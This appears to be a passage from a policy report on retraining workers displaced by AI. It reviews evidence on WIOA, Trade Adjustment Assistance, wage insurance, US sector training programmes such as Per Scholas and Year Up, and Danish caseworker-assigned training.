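Each part runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no change. A person who returns to the same job at the same pay scores 0 overall. A person who scores 0.2 on pay, and whose new job is as routine as the old one, scores 0.10 overall. A person whose pay is unchanged and who scores 0.2 on both kinds of task also scores 0.10 overall.

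In a random tenth of the records, the pay component averaged 0.11 and each of the two task components averaged 0.01. With pay weighted at one half and each task component at one quarter, the overall average is 0.06. Jacobs and Canedy report 0.05, and rounding in the published components can only just account for the difference. Half of all participants scored 0.01 or less.

More than nine-tenths of that small average comes from pay, and very little from a change in the kind of work. About 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. WIOA may not have caused the pay rise, because many people enter the programme when their earnings are unusually low. Jacobs and Canedy conclude that WIOA works as a second chance for vulnerable people, not as a way to move workers between industries.

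The index can be calculated only for people with pay and occupation records from before and after the programme, and only about 1% had all of them. This excludes everyone who left without finding work, so the true average is probably lower. The follow-up lasts only a year, so it could miss later gains. There is also no comparison group, so the index cannot show what WIOA caused.

The measure of routine work also suits the previous wave of automation better than the present one. A filing clerk who becomes a junior copywriter counts as a success on the index because the new job is less routine, although a language model can do much of a copywriter's job. Jacobs and Canedy chose the routine-work measure because AI had hardly begun to affect jobs in the years they studied, and because a high AI exposure score does not show whether AI will replace a worker or make her more productive.

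People who received training scored slightly higher than those who didn't, by about 0.02. Apprenticeships, in which an employer pays trainees while they learn, had the best results of any kind of training but made up only 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24. Some of their advantage must come from employers choosing their apprentices and giving them a job from the first day.

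## Help for workers who lost jobs to trade: Trade Adjustment Assistance

Laid-off workers can apply for federal training vouchers regardless of why they lost their jobs. Between 1962 and 2022 the government also ran a more generous programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), for people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. TAA is the closest American precedent for a programme that would help only people displaced by AI, because applicants had to show why they had lost their jobs.

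President Kennedy proposed TAA alongside tariff cuts. He expected the country as a whole to gain from freer trade and argued that the workers it hurt should not have to "bear the full brunt of the impact".

### How the programme worked

Three or more workers, their employer, a union or a state job centre could file a petition with the Department of Labor within a year of a layoff. According to Hyman (2018), *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, an investigator in Washington then checked whether imports had cut the company's sales, the company had moved production abroad, or it was a supplier or customer of a firm hit in one of those ways. Investigators could subpoena company records and usually decided within 60 days.

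An approval, which the department called a certification, covered a whole plant. It reached back to layoffs up to a year before the petition and forward for two years after the decision. Workers who lost their jobs in that window could get:

- training for up to two years, or three if they needed remedial classes, at a median cost of about $7,500 a year
- payments equal to their unemployment benefit while they trained, for up to three years in total, with a median of about $15,000 a year
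- 90% of the cost of looking for work elsewhere and moving there
- from 2002, a tax credit towards health insurance
- from 2002, wage insurance if they were 50 or older, which made up part of the difference if their next job paid less

The average WIOA voucher is only $2,500. Help with moving accounted for less than 0.1% of TAA's spending, so in practice the programme mostly paid for training and trainees' living costs.

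Many trainees prepared for occupations that were growing at the time. Between 2001 and 2007, the most common choices included computer operator, office clerk, medical assistant and nursing aide. The first two now look vulnerable to automation. People who had made men's clothing often retrained as sewing machine operators, and so stayed in the industry that had just laid them off.

Access to the programme depended heavily on the politics of the day, according to Leibenluft's (2026) *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank. The first law was so strict that officials approved none of the 26 petitions they received in its first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and officials approved 81% of claims in 1980. In each of the next two years, under President Reagan, they approved fewer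 than 15%. Congress extended the programme to service workers in 2009 but let it lapse in 2022, and it now serves only workers already approved by then.

### How many workers it reached

In the early 2000s American manufacturers were cutting about 500,000 jobs a year. TAA certifications covered roughly 160,000 workers a year, and about 40,000 entered training, according to Hindustan Times. That is about one person entering training for every 12 factory jobs lost. *TAA Information Activities for FY 2003* (Division of Trade Adjustment Assistance, 2008) gives the Labor Department's own counts.

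| Fiscal year | Workers covered by certifications | New trainees | Trainees per 100 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 197,748 | 43,672 | 22 |
| 2004 | 149,705 | 50,929 | 34 |
| 2005 | 118,024 | 38,207 | 32 |
| 2006 | 119,636 | 37,426 | 31 |
| 2007 | 146,983 | 49,339 | 34 |

The figure of one in 12 makes the programme look worse than it was, because many of those factory jobs were lost for reasons other than trade. Estimates of the jobs lost to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2011 range from about 1 million in factories to 2 million across the economy, or 90,000 to 180,000 a year. The department certified about that many workers a year, though not necessarily the ones who had lost jobs to imports, and the certified total is only an estimate of how many people the petitions might eventually cover. Still, the bigger drop in numbers came after certification, when seven in ten covered workers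 did not start training.

Some workers had good reasons not to seek help. *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, a 2006 study by GAO, Congress's auditor, examined layoffs at five plants. It found that workers who never visited a job centre most often said that they needed work immediately or didn't need help finding it. At three of the plants, more than 60% had found new jobs by the time of the survey. But applications were cumbersome, and workers could wait nearly a year for training to begin, so someone with a mortgage may take the first job on offer long before then.

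### The 2012 evaluation

The best-known evaluation of TAA was unfavourable. Anyone who qualified had a legal right to the benefits, so the Department of Labor could not run a randomised trial. Instead, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants in 26 states with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefit but had not used TAA. Both groups came from manufacturing, lived in the same areas and had lost their jobs at about the same time, mostly in 2005 and 2006. The study also matched them on age, past pay, education, health and other characteristics, and followed them for four years.

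TAA got more people into training. About 66% of participants received training, compared with 27% of nonparticipants, and they spent an average of 49 weeks in it, versus six. By the end, 51% had gained a qualification, compared with 21%.

The training had not paid off within four years. For the first two years, while many were studying, participants worked and earned much less than the comparison group. The gap then narrowed, but in the fourth year participants still earned about $3,300 less, although they worked almost as many weeks (33 against 35). Only 37% of those who had trained for an occupation were working in it. The evaluators estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, counting lost earnings and the cost of the services but not any benefit from freer trade.

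Schochet and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in their comparison. Many trainees looked for work during the worst of the 2008–09 recession, while most of the comparison group had found jobs before it. Participants may also have differed from the others in ways that no survey recorded, since someone who expects to find a job within a month has little reason to sign up for two years of training. The results changed when the researchers compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefit. In that comparison, TAA had a positive effect on employment by the end and no effect on earnings, which they considered the most favourable plausible estimate.

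### Comparing lenient and strict investigators

The economist Benjamin Hyman, who later led the study of workers retraining from AI-exposed jobs, avoided the problem of who signs up by using differences among TAA investigators. Some approved far more petitions than others. The department assigned cases mainly by investigators' workload and partly by their experience with an industry, so two similar groups of workers could get different answers depending on who handled their petitions.

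Suppose lenient investigators approve 80% of petitions and strict ones approve 40%. Workers do not choose their investigator, so assume the two groups are otherwise alike, including in motivation and health. If workers assigned to lenient investigators later earn $2,000 a year more on average, the extra 40 approvals per 100 petitions must explain the difference. The additional approved workers therefore gained an average of $2,000 divided by 0.4, or $5,000 a year.

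Hyman applied this method to about 300,000 workers, using 20 years of Census Bureau earnings records. Because some investigators specialised by industry, he compared them only within the same industry. As a check, he compared workers' earnings before the layoffs and found no difference between those whose petitions later went to lenient investigators and the rest.

Approved workers gave up about $10,000 of income while training. Ten years after the decision, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without TAA. About two-thirds of the gain came from working more often, and the rest from higher pay. In high-unemployment areas, approval also made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

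The yearly gain shrank and had vanished by the tenth year, but it lasted in states with longer training courses. Hyman therefore suspected that short vocational courses taught skills that soon went out of date. He estimated that the programme's return to society was between 0% and 9.1% a year and called this a lower bound.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they followed workers for different lengths of time. A study that ends after two years captures only the income that trainees gave up. A study that looks only at pay in the tenth year finds no effect, even though the workers have gained $50,000 in between. Schochet and colleagues followed workers for four years, which covers all of the cost but only the start of any gain.

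But Hyman's approved workers were already ahead by the third year, when the participants in the 2012 study were still behind. The comparison group probably matters more. When Hyman compared approved with denied workers, allowing for industry and other recorded differences, approval appeared to lower earnings by $964 a year. The investigator method, which is meant to account for hidden differences between the workers as well, gave a gain of $10,256 a year from much the same data.

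That makes it likely that the 2012 study was too pessimistic, but Hyman's figure is hard to accept in full. Press accounts often credit the $50,000 to people who trained, but it is an average for workers with an approved petition, whether or not they used the programme. Schochet and colleagues found that about half of eligible workers received a significant TAA service. If the other half gained nothing, participants gained $100,000 each over the decade. These people had earned about $27,000 a year before the layoff, and the randomised trials of general job training found average gains of about $1,000 a year. TAA offered longer training, but ten times the gain is a lot to credit to it. (The gain of $10,256 a year would also add up to about $92,000 over nine years, well above Hyman's own total. He counted some missing years as zero earnings in the total, which may explain the gap.)

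The investigator method also measures the effect only in borderline cases, where investigators might disagree about approving a plant, so the result may not hold for workers whose jobs had most obviously gone abroad. The data covered 24 states and Washington, DC, but not Michigan or Ohio. Taken together, the evidence suggests that long, well-supported retraining can raise displaced workers' earnings for several years, but the size of the gain is still uncertain.

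### Wage insurance

TAA's other benefit for older workers has a better record. Under the permanent version that began in 2009, workers aged 50 or over could skip training and take a lower-paid job, and the government paid half the difference in wages for up to two years. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 job received $5,000 a year. The total could not exceed $10,000, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000.

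*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses the age limit as a natural experiment, comparing people who lost a job shortly before turning 50 with people who lost one shortly after. The two groups should be much alike, except that only the older group qualified for wage insurance immediately. Both could get TAA training and extended benefits, so the comparison shows what wage insurance added to that support.

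The rules for federal disability benefits also loosen at 50, which draws some people out of work. To account for this, Hyman and colleagues looked at workers whose TAA petitions the department had denied, and who had no wage insurance at any age. Two years after the layoff, those who had been just over 50 were replacing 7.1 percentage points less of their old earnings than those just under 50. Among workers from approved plants, the older group was replacing 7.0 points more. The researchers took the difference, about 14 points, as the effect of wage insurance.

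Half of that estimate depends on the assumption that disability benefits affected both groups equally. Hyman and colleagues tested this assumption at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but wage insurance does not change. Employment among workers from approved plants fell at that age about as much as it had at 50 among the denied workers, which supports the assumption.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. This effect disappeared by the end of the fourth year, but by then eligible workers had earned $18,260 (27%) more, not counting the insurance payments. Most of the earnings gain came from returning to work sooner. The payments make a lower offer worth taking, and offers tend to get worse the longer someone is unemployed, so eligible workers did not end up in noticeably worse-paid jobs. They were no more likely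 to change industry, although some supporters had hoped they would be.

The programme also appears to have saved public money. Hyman and colleagues estimate that each eligible worker cost at most about $3,100 in payments and administration, and brought in or saved $10,818 through higher tax payments and lower unemployment benefits. Slightly over half of that came from savings on unemployment benefits, which lasted unusually long under TAA. Even without those savings, the extra tax would cover the cost.

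These results may not carry over to a large scheme. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for wage insurance, and employers didn't know who they were. If millions qualified, employers could offer lower wages and let the government make up half the difference. The effects also depend on the rules. A Canadian trial paid 75% of the wage gap but required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and its effects were modest because many couldn't find one in time.

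### Proving that AI cost the job

A trade investigator could look for lost orders or a new factory abroad, but job losses caused by AI leave less evidence. If a company installed a chatbot and cut 30 of its 100 support staff in a year when sales also fell, an investigator would have to decide how many of the 30 would have lost their jobs anyway, and even the managers might not know.

Employers would also have a lot of influence over the answer. TAA petitions from companies had an approval rate 22 percentage points higher than those from state job centres. Under an AI programme, a company that didn't want publicity about replacing staff could stay silent, and its workers would struggle to prove their case. Another company could blame AI for ordinary layoffs so that the public would pay to help its workers. Hyman had a similar worry about trade, that a company might lay off more people if it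 knew its plant had been approved.

Even in trade cases, similar workers often got different decisions depending on which investigator handled them. Hyman's method works only because of these differences, which were unfair to workers assigned a strict investigator.

A government could cover whole occupations or industries instead of judging each layoff. The Century Foundation, a think tank, proposed opening TAA to people displaced by technology, with the Department of Labor keeping a list of affected occupations. Congress once considered certifying whole industries hit by trade, and GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2007) concluded that this would probably make more workers eligible but would be difficult to design. Using a list is quicker than investigating each layoff, but officials would have to draw it up from forecasts or from measures of what AI could do, which are poor guides to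 who will lose a job. Leibenluft would accept the resulting errors. He argues that TAA's administrators spent too much effort keeping out ineligible people, since anyone let in by mistake would still have been unemployed and in need of help.

### People whom nobody hired

A list of occupations would not solve the other problem, which is that AI may reduce employment mainly by slowing hiring. A TAA claim began with a layoff at a particular plant. A 23-year-old who applies for 200 junior marketing jobs and gets none has no former employer to name in a petition, and cannot know which companies would have hired her without AI.

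Of TAA's main benefits, only training could help her, and only if the government offered it to people who are out of work for any reason. Wage insurance pays half the gap between an old wage and a new one, and she has no old wage. Unemployment benefit also depends on past earnings, as the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains.

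### Should the cause matter at all?

The strongest reason to single out one cause of job loss is political. If a government promotes a change that benefits most people, it can ask them to compensate those it harms, which may keep the change popular. Leibenluft cites some evidence for this. Voters punished the governing party more for job losses due to foreign competition, especially where more workers had been refused TAA. American counties with more successful petitions also made fewer requests for tariffs. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on wage insurance because it compares places that differ in many ways. Leibenluft also suggests paying for help with a tax on those who profit most from AI, which would be easier to defend if the money went to people whom AI had harmed.

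The main objection is fairness. A laid-off analyst might get two years of paid training because software replaced him, while a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt got a small voucher. Critics on both the right and the left made this complaint about TAA. In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Muhlhausen (2013) objected to "overly generous benefits for a small fraction of laid-off workers". President Nixon had proposed in 1973 to phase the programme out and improve unemployment benefits for everyone. Leibenluft takes a similar view on AI and would give most of the help to all displaced workers, with a supplement for those hit unusually hard by a new technology.

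Cost makes it difficult to help everyone who loses a job. TAA spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each. Even at the very low rate of late November 2026, Americans would file more than 9 million first claims for unemployment benefit in a year. Spending as much on one claimant in ten as TAA spent on each participant would cost about $25 billion a year. TAA spent no more than $1 billion a year even in 2010 and 2011, when about 200,000 workers used it. A universal programme would therefore have to offer less to each person, or Congress would have to spend far more than it did on TAA in those years.

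Wage insurance may be an exception. If it pays for itself, a government saves nothing by spending months finding out why a worker lost their job. The favourable evidence comes from people aged about 50 in a very small programme, so a cautious government could drop the trade test for that age group first and keep the age limit. Researchers could then compare people on either side of the age limit again, in a scheme large enough to show whether employers cut their wage offers.

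## Training built with employers in one industry

Some clothing workers used Trade Adjustment Assistance to retrain as sewing machine operators, for an industry that was still shedding jobs. Sector programmes are meant to avoid that mistake. Their staff start with an industry that is hiring locally and ask its employers what they need before recruiting people to train.

In the late 1980s, community organisations began building training programmes with employers in a single industry, and Congress made this approach part of federal training policy in the 2014 job-training law, WIOA. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised trials of eight such programmes, with a total of 6,465 people. Two of its four authors work for MDRC, the research organisation that ran one of the trials.

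### From application to job

Per Scholas, a non-profit that began in the Bronx, trains low-income adults for jobs in information technology. Applicants need a high school diploma or its equivalent. Staff also ask them to attend interviews and information sessions, partly to see whether they turn up. The staff look for people who can finish the course and do well in the field, but turn away anyone qualified enough to find a job easily without help, according to Social Programs That Work's *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*.

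The course lasts 15 weeks and prepares trainees for certificates that employers across the industry recognise. Trainees also practise interviews and write CVs. Sector programmes usually help with the problems that make people drop out, such as a crisis at home, and their staff introduce graduates to employers and vouch for them. Staff stay in touch with both after the hire, so that graduates are less likely to lose the job over a dispute at work or a family emergency. Per Scholas spends about $8,000 per person (in 2025 dollars) on all this.

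Employers help shape the course. According to AIR (2025), a research organisation, one employer said of Per Scholas's requests for feedback, "Positive or negative, they always want to hear it". This contact may have helped Per Scholas keep up with the market. In the early 2000s it taught people to repair and refurbish computers, and a decade later it taught a wider range of IT skills.

Other sector programmes take longer. Project QUEST in San Antonio sends people to community college full-time, mostly for health care jobs such as nursing, and supports them with weekly group meetings. Trainees stay for 23 months on average, and the programme costs about $14,400 per person, according to Social Programs That Work's *Project QUEST*. Year Up gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes in IT or finance, then a six-month internship, often at a large company. It pays them $150 a week during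 the classes and $220 a week during the internship. Year Up costs $28,290 per person, and employers cover 59% of that by paying for the interns.

### What the trials found

In each trial, the programme screened applicants and then held a lottery among those who passed. Screening therefore cannot explain the gap between lottery winners and losers, since both groups had passed it. The results apply only to people who could pass the screening.

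| Trial | People | Earnings gain in second year | Gain in a later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (Per Scholas and two others) | 1,014 | 29% | No longer follow-up |
| WorkAdvance (Per Scholas and three others) | 2,564 | 14% | 12% in year 6 |
| Year Up | 2,544 | 39% | 30% in year 7 |
| Project QUEST | About 340 | Small loss | 15% in year 11 |

All the gains are per person offered a place. They are far larger than the average gain from general job training, which is about $1,000 a year.

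The earnings gain in the seventh year of the Year Up trial was $8,251, and Social Programs That Work reports sizeable effects at nearly all of the eight sites. The percentage gain, which was 41% in the third year, has probably slipped because the comparison group's pay rose while the dollar gain showed no sign of shrinking. In an earlier and much smaller trial of Year Up, with 143 people, the gain fell from 64% in the second year to 12% in the fourth. But the later figures compare trainees partly with other trainees, because the organisers let people who lost the lottery reapply after ten months, and about 30% of them joined the programme.

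Project QUEST's trainees earned slightly less than the comparison group for two years, because most of them were still at college. Their earnings gains became statistically significant only in the fourth year. The gains were $5,726 in the ninth year and $4,616 in the eleventh, according to Arnold Ventures' *Long-term (9- and 11-year) earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial*. The eleventh-year figure is less certain, because a gap that large would arise by chance up to one time in ten if the programme had no effect. Arnold Ventures, a charity, paid for the long follow-ups of both QUEST and WorkAdvance, and its staff write the Social Programs That Work reviews.

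The US Education Department's What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research, has been more doubtful about QUEST and Year Up. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* explains that the Clearinghouse's reports often include only studies that had been available for at least a year, and sometimes two or three. A reviewer who saw only QUEST's earlier results would have concluded that the programme cost its trainees money.

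WorkAdvance is the most informative of the four trials because four organisations tried to follow the same model in different industries. The table shows the average gain over the second and third years.

| Organisation | Industry | Most common job in that industry, with its average pay | Annual earnings gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York | IT | Computer support specialist, $49,000 | $4,877 (31%) |
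| Towards Employment, north-east Ohio | Health care, manufacturing | Personal care aide, $13,000 | $1,532 (12%) |
| Madison Strategies, Tulsa | Transport, manufacturing | Lorry driver, $30,000 | $870 (6%) |
| St. Nick's Alliance, New York | Pest control, environmental clean-up | Pest control worker, $27,000 | −$90 (−1%) |

Only Per Scholas had a statistically significant gain of its own in this analysis. It still stood out after seven years, according to Arnold Ventures' *Workforce Training Programs That Deliver*, and over ten years its trainees earned about 15% more than the comparison group. The early gain was 31%, so a ten-year average of 15% implies that the advantage roughly halved, at least as a percentage of the comparison group's earnings.

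Even so, Per Scholas was good value. Over five years, its trainees earned on average $28,661 more than the comparison group, and the program cost $4,459 more per person than the services the comparison group found elsewhere. Year Up's benefits over the same period came to $1.66 for every dollar of cost.

According to Per Scholas' own figures, cited by America Forward, its learners earn on average three times their previous wage in their first job after the course. In the trial, people who won the lottery earned about $20,600 a year in the second and third years, compared with about $15,800 for those who lost. The tripling therefore includes a recovery in earnings that many learners would have made without the course.

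### Why the gains are large

Sector programmes raise pay more than they raise employment. Over the second and third years, WorkAdvance participants earned $3,930 more than the comparison group ($1,965 a year) but had earnings in only 0.25 more quarters. If that extra work explained the whole gain, participants would have earned about $15,700 per extra quarter, while the comparison group earned about $5,800 in each quarter they worked. Most of the money must have gone to people who would have had a job anyway and got a better one.

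Katz and colleagues trace those better jobs mainly to the choice of industry. Two years after the lottery, 45% of WorkAdvance participants had worked in the target industry in their current or latest job, compared with 21% of the others. They were also in occupations that pay 19% more on average. St. Nick's Alliance was an exception. It moved people into pest control and environmental clean-up, but those industries paid about the same as the jobs its trainees would otherwise have found, so their earnings did not rise.

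Moving people into the target industry does not seem to explain the whole increase in pay. If it did, each person the programmes moved there would have to gain about $10,500 a year, but people in the comparison group who worked in the industry earned only about $5,000 more than those who didn't. The programmes may have found their graduates better positions within the industry, or taught skills that also raised pay elsewhere. Errors in how the survey classified people's jobs might also have made the $5,000 gap look too small.

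The second part of the explanation is the certificate. Employers hesitate to pay for training in skills that workers can take to a competitor, but an outside organisation can provide it. More than half of the people offered a place at Per Scholas in the WorkAdvance trial gained a relevant certificate, against 8% of the comparison group. Katz and colleagues test this account by asking how long the gains last. If the gains came only from a temporary shortage of trained workers, they would disappear as other people trained for the same jobs. They lasted at least five years in all three trials that followed people for that long, which supports the idea of a lasting shortage of training. However, Per Scholas' percentage gain halved, which suggests that some of the advantage was temporary.

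A trial in Uganda provides separate evidence that certificates help. Young people who took vocational courses with a certificate kept their earnings gains for longer than those who trained for the same length of time inside a single firm.

Weak evidence from WorkAdvance suggests that support with job hunting and daily problems would not have been enough without the training. Two of its organisations, Madison Strategies and Towards Employment, at first tried something close to support alone, placing about half of their participants in jobs straight away. They found the results poor and switched to training almost everyone first. People who joined after the change gained more, but the organisations did not choose at random who trained first, and the difference between early and late joiners could be due to chance.

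The evidence about screening is the thinnest. Katz and colleagues suggest that employers who normally ignore applicants without degrees may consider those a trusted organisation has screened. Year Up, which screens unusually hard, also has the largest gains. But it also differs from the other programmes in its internships, industries and trainees' ages. None of the four trials varied the entry requirements while keeping the rest of the programme the same, so nobody knows how much of the gain would remain if those requirements were lower.

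### Copies that failed

The best-known failure was an attempt to copy a successful programme, the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, California, which taught young people in a setting like a workplace and involved local employers. Two studies in the late 1980s found large gains in jobs and pay, so the Department of Labor began evaluating copies of the programme in the mid-1990s (MDRC 2005). Every copy failed, according to The Stochastic Parrot's summary of the Roodman and Massenkoff review, an Anthropic publication covering 56 trials.

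Three newer programmes, including one in San Diego and one in Seattle, trained people for health care jobs in six to eight months. None produced a detectable rise in earnings within three years. Katz and colleagues give two likely reasons. People offered a place received little more training than the comparison group, and the programmes seem to have aimed at lower-paid health jobs than Project QUEST did. Organisers could avoid both problems by checking what courses already exist and what the jobs pay.

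Some later attempts failed, but a manufacturing programme in Illinois raised earnings by 28% in the second year, almost the same as an earlier Milwaukee programme with a similar focus. A college in Arizona ran longer health courses that produced many more qualifications but no clear earnings gain by the third year. It is too early to call that a failure, because QUEST's trainees had no clear gain by then either.

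Some of the failures may also be modest successes that the trials were too small to detect. With about 700 people at each site and the margins of error that Katz and colleagues report, a trial could reliably detect only gains of at least $2,600 to $3,700 a year. A new site that raised pay by $1,500, more than the average for general training, would usually show no significant effect. Madison Strategies and Towards Employment may be modest successes of this kind, since their benefits appear to exceed their costs over five years.

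### How long it takes to build one

According to Work Shift, Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that an organisation can need years to win employers' trust and learn to track local demand for skills. The history of the successful programmes fits that. Per Scholas had existed for most of a decade when its first trial began in 2003. Madison Strategies and Towards Employment essentially built new programmes for WorkAdvance, and their gains were smaller. General training experience may not be enough, because St. Nick's Alliance had run vocational courses for ten years, though without all the parts of the WorkAdvance model.

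San Antonio has tried to go faster with Ready to Work, a taxpayer-funded scheme that has had a proven organisation, Project QUEST, as one of its four contractors from the start. The scheme has still struggled to reach the goals that city leaders set when they campaigned for it, according to the San Antonio Report.

Even Per Scholas has not yet shown that it can repeat its success outside the Bronx, where both of its trials took place. It now has sites in other cities, and Straight Talk on Evidence urged a new trial at one or more of them, arguing that many promising early findings disappear when researchers repeat a study. As of November 2025, a trial was under way outside New York.

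### How far the model could stretch in an AI shock

Per Scholas and three other leading programmes admit only about one applicant in five, according to The Stochastic Parrot. If 10,000 people in a city lost their jobs and all of them applied, about 8,000 would need some other kind of help. Averaged over all applicants, the $4,877 annual gain from Per Scholas falls to about $975, roughly what general training achieves for each person offered a place. Per Scholas is still much cheaper, at about $1,600 per applicant. Lower admission standards would reach more people, but they might gain less, and employers might begin to doubt the organisation's recommendations.

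For now, the number of training places is a tighter limit. Per Scholas wants to train 25,000 people a year by 2030, partly through local partner organisations, according to BriefGlance's *Per Scholas Unveils Blueprint to Bridge US Tech Talent Gap*. It has taught a little over 30,000 people in total. Goldman Sachs' forecast works out to about a million workers displaced by AI each year, so even if Per Scholas reached its target, it could train only about one in 40 of them.

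Those workers would also differ from the people in the trials, who were mostly out of work, on low incomes and without a degree. People in the WorkAdvance comparison group earned an average of $14,636 a year. A support job at $49,000 would pay far more than that, but it would be a large pay cut for an insurance manager who used to earn $90,000, and the screening rules might exclude her as overqualified. The QUEST trial offers some encouragement for older workers, because participants aged 25 to 64 were more likely to earn at least $24,000 a year than those aged 18 to 24, according to CBPP, a think tank that works on poverty. But the trial was small, so each age group contained few people, and older people may earn more without any programme.

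Professionals would probably need longer courses, and money to live on while they studied. Year Up's stipend of $150 a week would not cover most mortgages. A 23-month course at QUEST's price would cost about $43,000 per person if it included the $15,000 a year in income support that a typical TAA trainee received. That is more than five times the cost of Per Scholas.

Choosing an industry would also become harder. Year Up and Per Scholas prepare people for junior jobs in finance and IT, fields where AI can do a growing share of the work. Participants in all four trials enrolled before ChatGPT existed, so the results come from a time when those jobs were a safer choice. Hyman and colleagues found that workers from AI-exposed occupations gained less when they trained for other AI-intensive work. Health care looks safer, but many of its entry-level jobs pay little, including the personal care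 aide jobs that some Ohio trainees took.

A sector programme also depends on employers who want to hire. Year Up relies on them for more than half of its budget, and a company that has stopped recruiting juniors has little reason to pay for interns. A slump would also weaken the case for these programmes because their trainees might take jobs from other people. In a French experiment that Katz and colleagues cite, helping some young people find work took jobs from others where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. Sector programmes reduce this problem by training people for occupations that are short of workers, but an AI shock might leave fewer of those.

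### Expanding early and measuring

Roodman and Massenkoff accept most of these limits but still think that programmes such as Year Up, Project QUEST and Per Scholas could contribute to a crash response. They recommend expanding one early. Relationships with employers take years to build, so a government that waited for mass layoffs would have to start from nothing when it most needed training places. If the layoffs never came, the money would still have helped people on low incomes.

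Expanding quickly risks producing another set of failed copies. *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training*, published by the conservative think tank AEI, describes three conditions that researchers at MDRC and AEI consider necessary. Copies have to stay close to the original program, there has to be a precise written account of what the original does, and funding has to be stable and flexible. That account is hard to write if much of the program's value lies in a manager's long acquaintance with a dozen local employers.

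Teaching online would make these programs cheaper to expand. Per Scholas and Year Up both moved courses online during the pandemic, but Katz and colleagues could not say whether the remote versions worked as well as the classroom ones.

A growing programme could also test whether its entry bar needs to be so high. It could hold a lottery among applicants who narrowly missed the bar, admit the winners and compare their later earnings with the losers'. To detect a gain as small as $1,000 a year, the trial would need roughly 5,000 to 10,000 people, several times as many as any of the four trials had. Per Scholas would have enough applicants if it came close to its target for 2030. Results would take at least two years for a short course and at least four for a long one like QUEST's.

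## Retraining schemes in Denmark, Sweden and Singapore

The American programmes with the best results are small, and the largest American programme spends only about $2,500 per trainee. Denmark, Sweden and Singapore organise retraining differently. Denmark makes training a condition of unemployment benefit, Sweden pays people to study while they still have a job to return to, and Singapore gives every adult citizen a training credit. Denmark has by far the best evidence on whether its approach works.

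### Denmark: training as a condition of benefit

Denmark spends as much as 2% of its national income on getting unemployed people back to work, through training, subsidised jobs and help with job hunting. The same share of the American economy would be about $600 billion a year. Workers who join a government-subsidised unemployment insurance fund can draw 90% of their previous pay, up to $3,075 a month, for up to two years. To keep the benefit, they must look for work, meet a caseworker and attend any course the caseworker assigns.

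Caseworkers send 39% of the people they meet to classroom training within a year of losing their jobs. The courses last 52 days on average and include forklift certification, computer skills and writing job applications.

Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2025), in *What Works for the Unemployed*, measured the effect of these courses by using the fact that many Danish job centres assign clients to caseworkers by birthday. One caseworker takes people born on the 1st to the 7th of any month, for example, and the next takes those born on the 8th to the 15th. Some caseworkers assign far more training than others, so the researchers could compare their clients much as Hyman compared workers assigned to lenient and strict trade investigators, with the advantage that assignment by birthday is closer to random than assignment by investigators' workload.

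Two years after losing their jobs, people whom a caseworker had sent to training were 21 percentage points more likely to be working. They worked 29 more hours a month, equal to 29% of their hours before the job loss. Their hourly pay was about the same, so the courses mainly helped people find work. The gains from skills courses came entirely from people moving to a new occupation, while job-search courses also helped people return to their old one sooner.

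Humlum and colleagues got the opposite result when they compared trainees with similar people who had not trained. Training then seemed to reduce employment, even after they allowed for education and four years of work history. A more careful version of that comparison still showed a loss of 13 hours a month. Someone with a job offer has good reason to avoid a course, and a caseworker has little reason to insist, so the people who take courses have worse prospects than their records suggest. This self-selection made a useful programme look harmful, as it probably did in the 2012 evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance.

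A gain of 21 points from a 52-day course is still hard to accept at face value, since American trials find two or three points per person offered a place. Humlum and colleagues point out that the people affected would have done badly without training, so they had room for a large improvement. The estimate is also imprecise. They put the gain for the average person sent to training at 24 hours a month, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 44.

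The method assumes that caseworkers who assign more training don't also help their clients in other ways. The researchers found that these caseworkers had about the same experience and workload as the others, and that clients who never met their caseworker did no better when that caseworker tended to assign more training. But the researchers could use records from only 51 of Denmark's 94 job centres. They also left out immigrants from non-Western countries, because the authorities record 1 January as the birthday of anyone who arrives without a birth certificate.

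Humlum and colleagues calculate that trainees' extra earnings come to 2.7 times the cost of the courses. The average trainee's earnings rose by about $750 a month.

People whose old jobs were easy to move abroad, many of them office clerks, seem to have gained most. Training raised their employment by 33 percentage points, compared with 16 for everyone else, and the researchers suggest reserving more places for them. However, a difference in working hours as large as the one they found would arise by chance about one time in seven, so the result justifies running a test but not yet redirecting the budget.

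### Danish workers who could not go back to their old jobs

A short course may not be enough for someone who can never return to their occupation. Humlum, Munch and Plato (2023), in *Changing Tracks*, studied Danes who had lost physical ability in an accident at work. The typical person was a 43-year-old man with a vocational qualification and a physically demanding job. After the accident, earnings fell by about 40% and stayed at that level.

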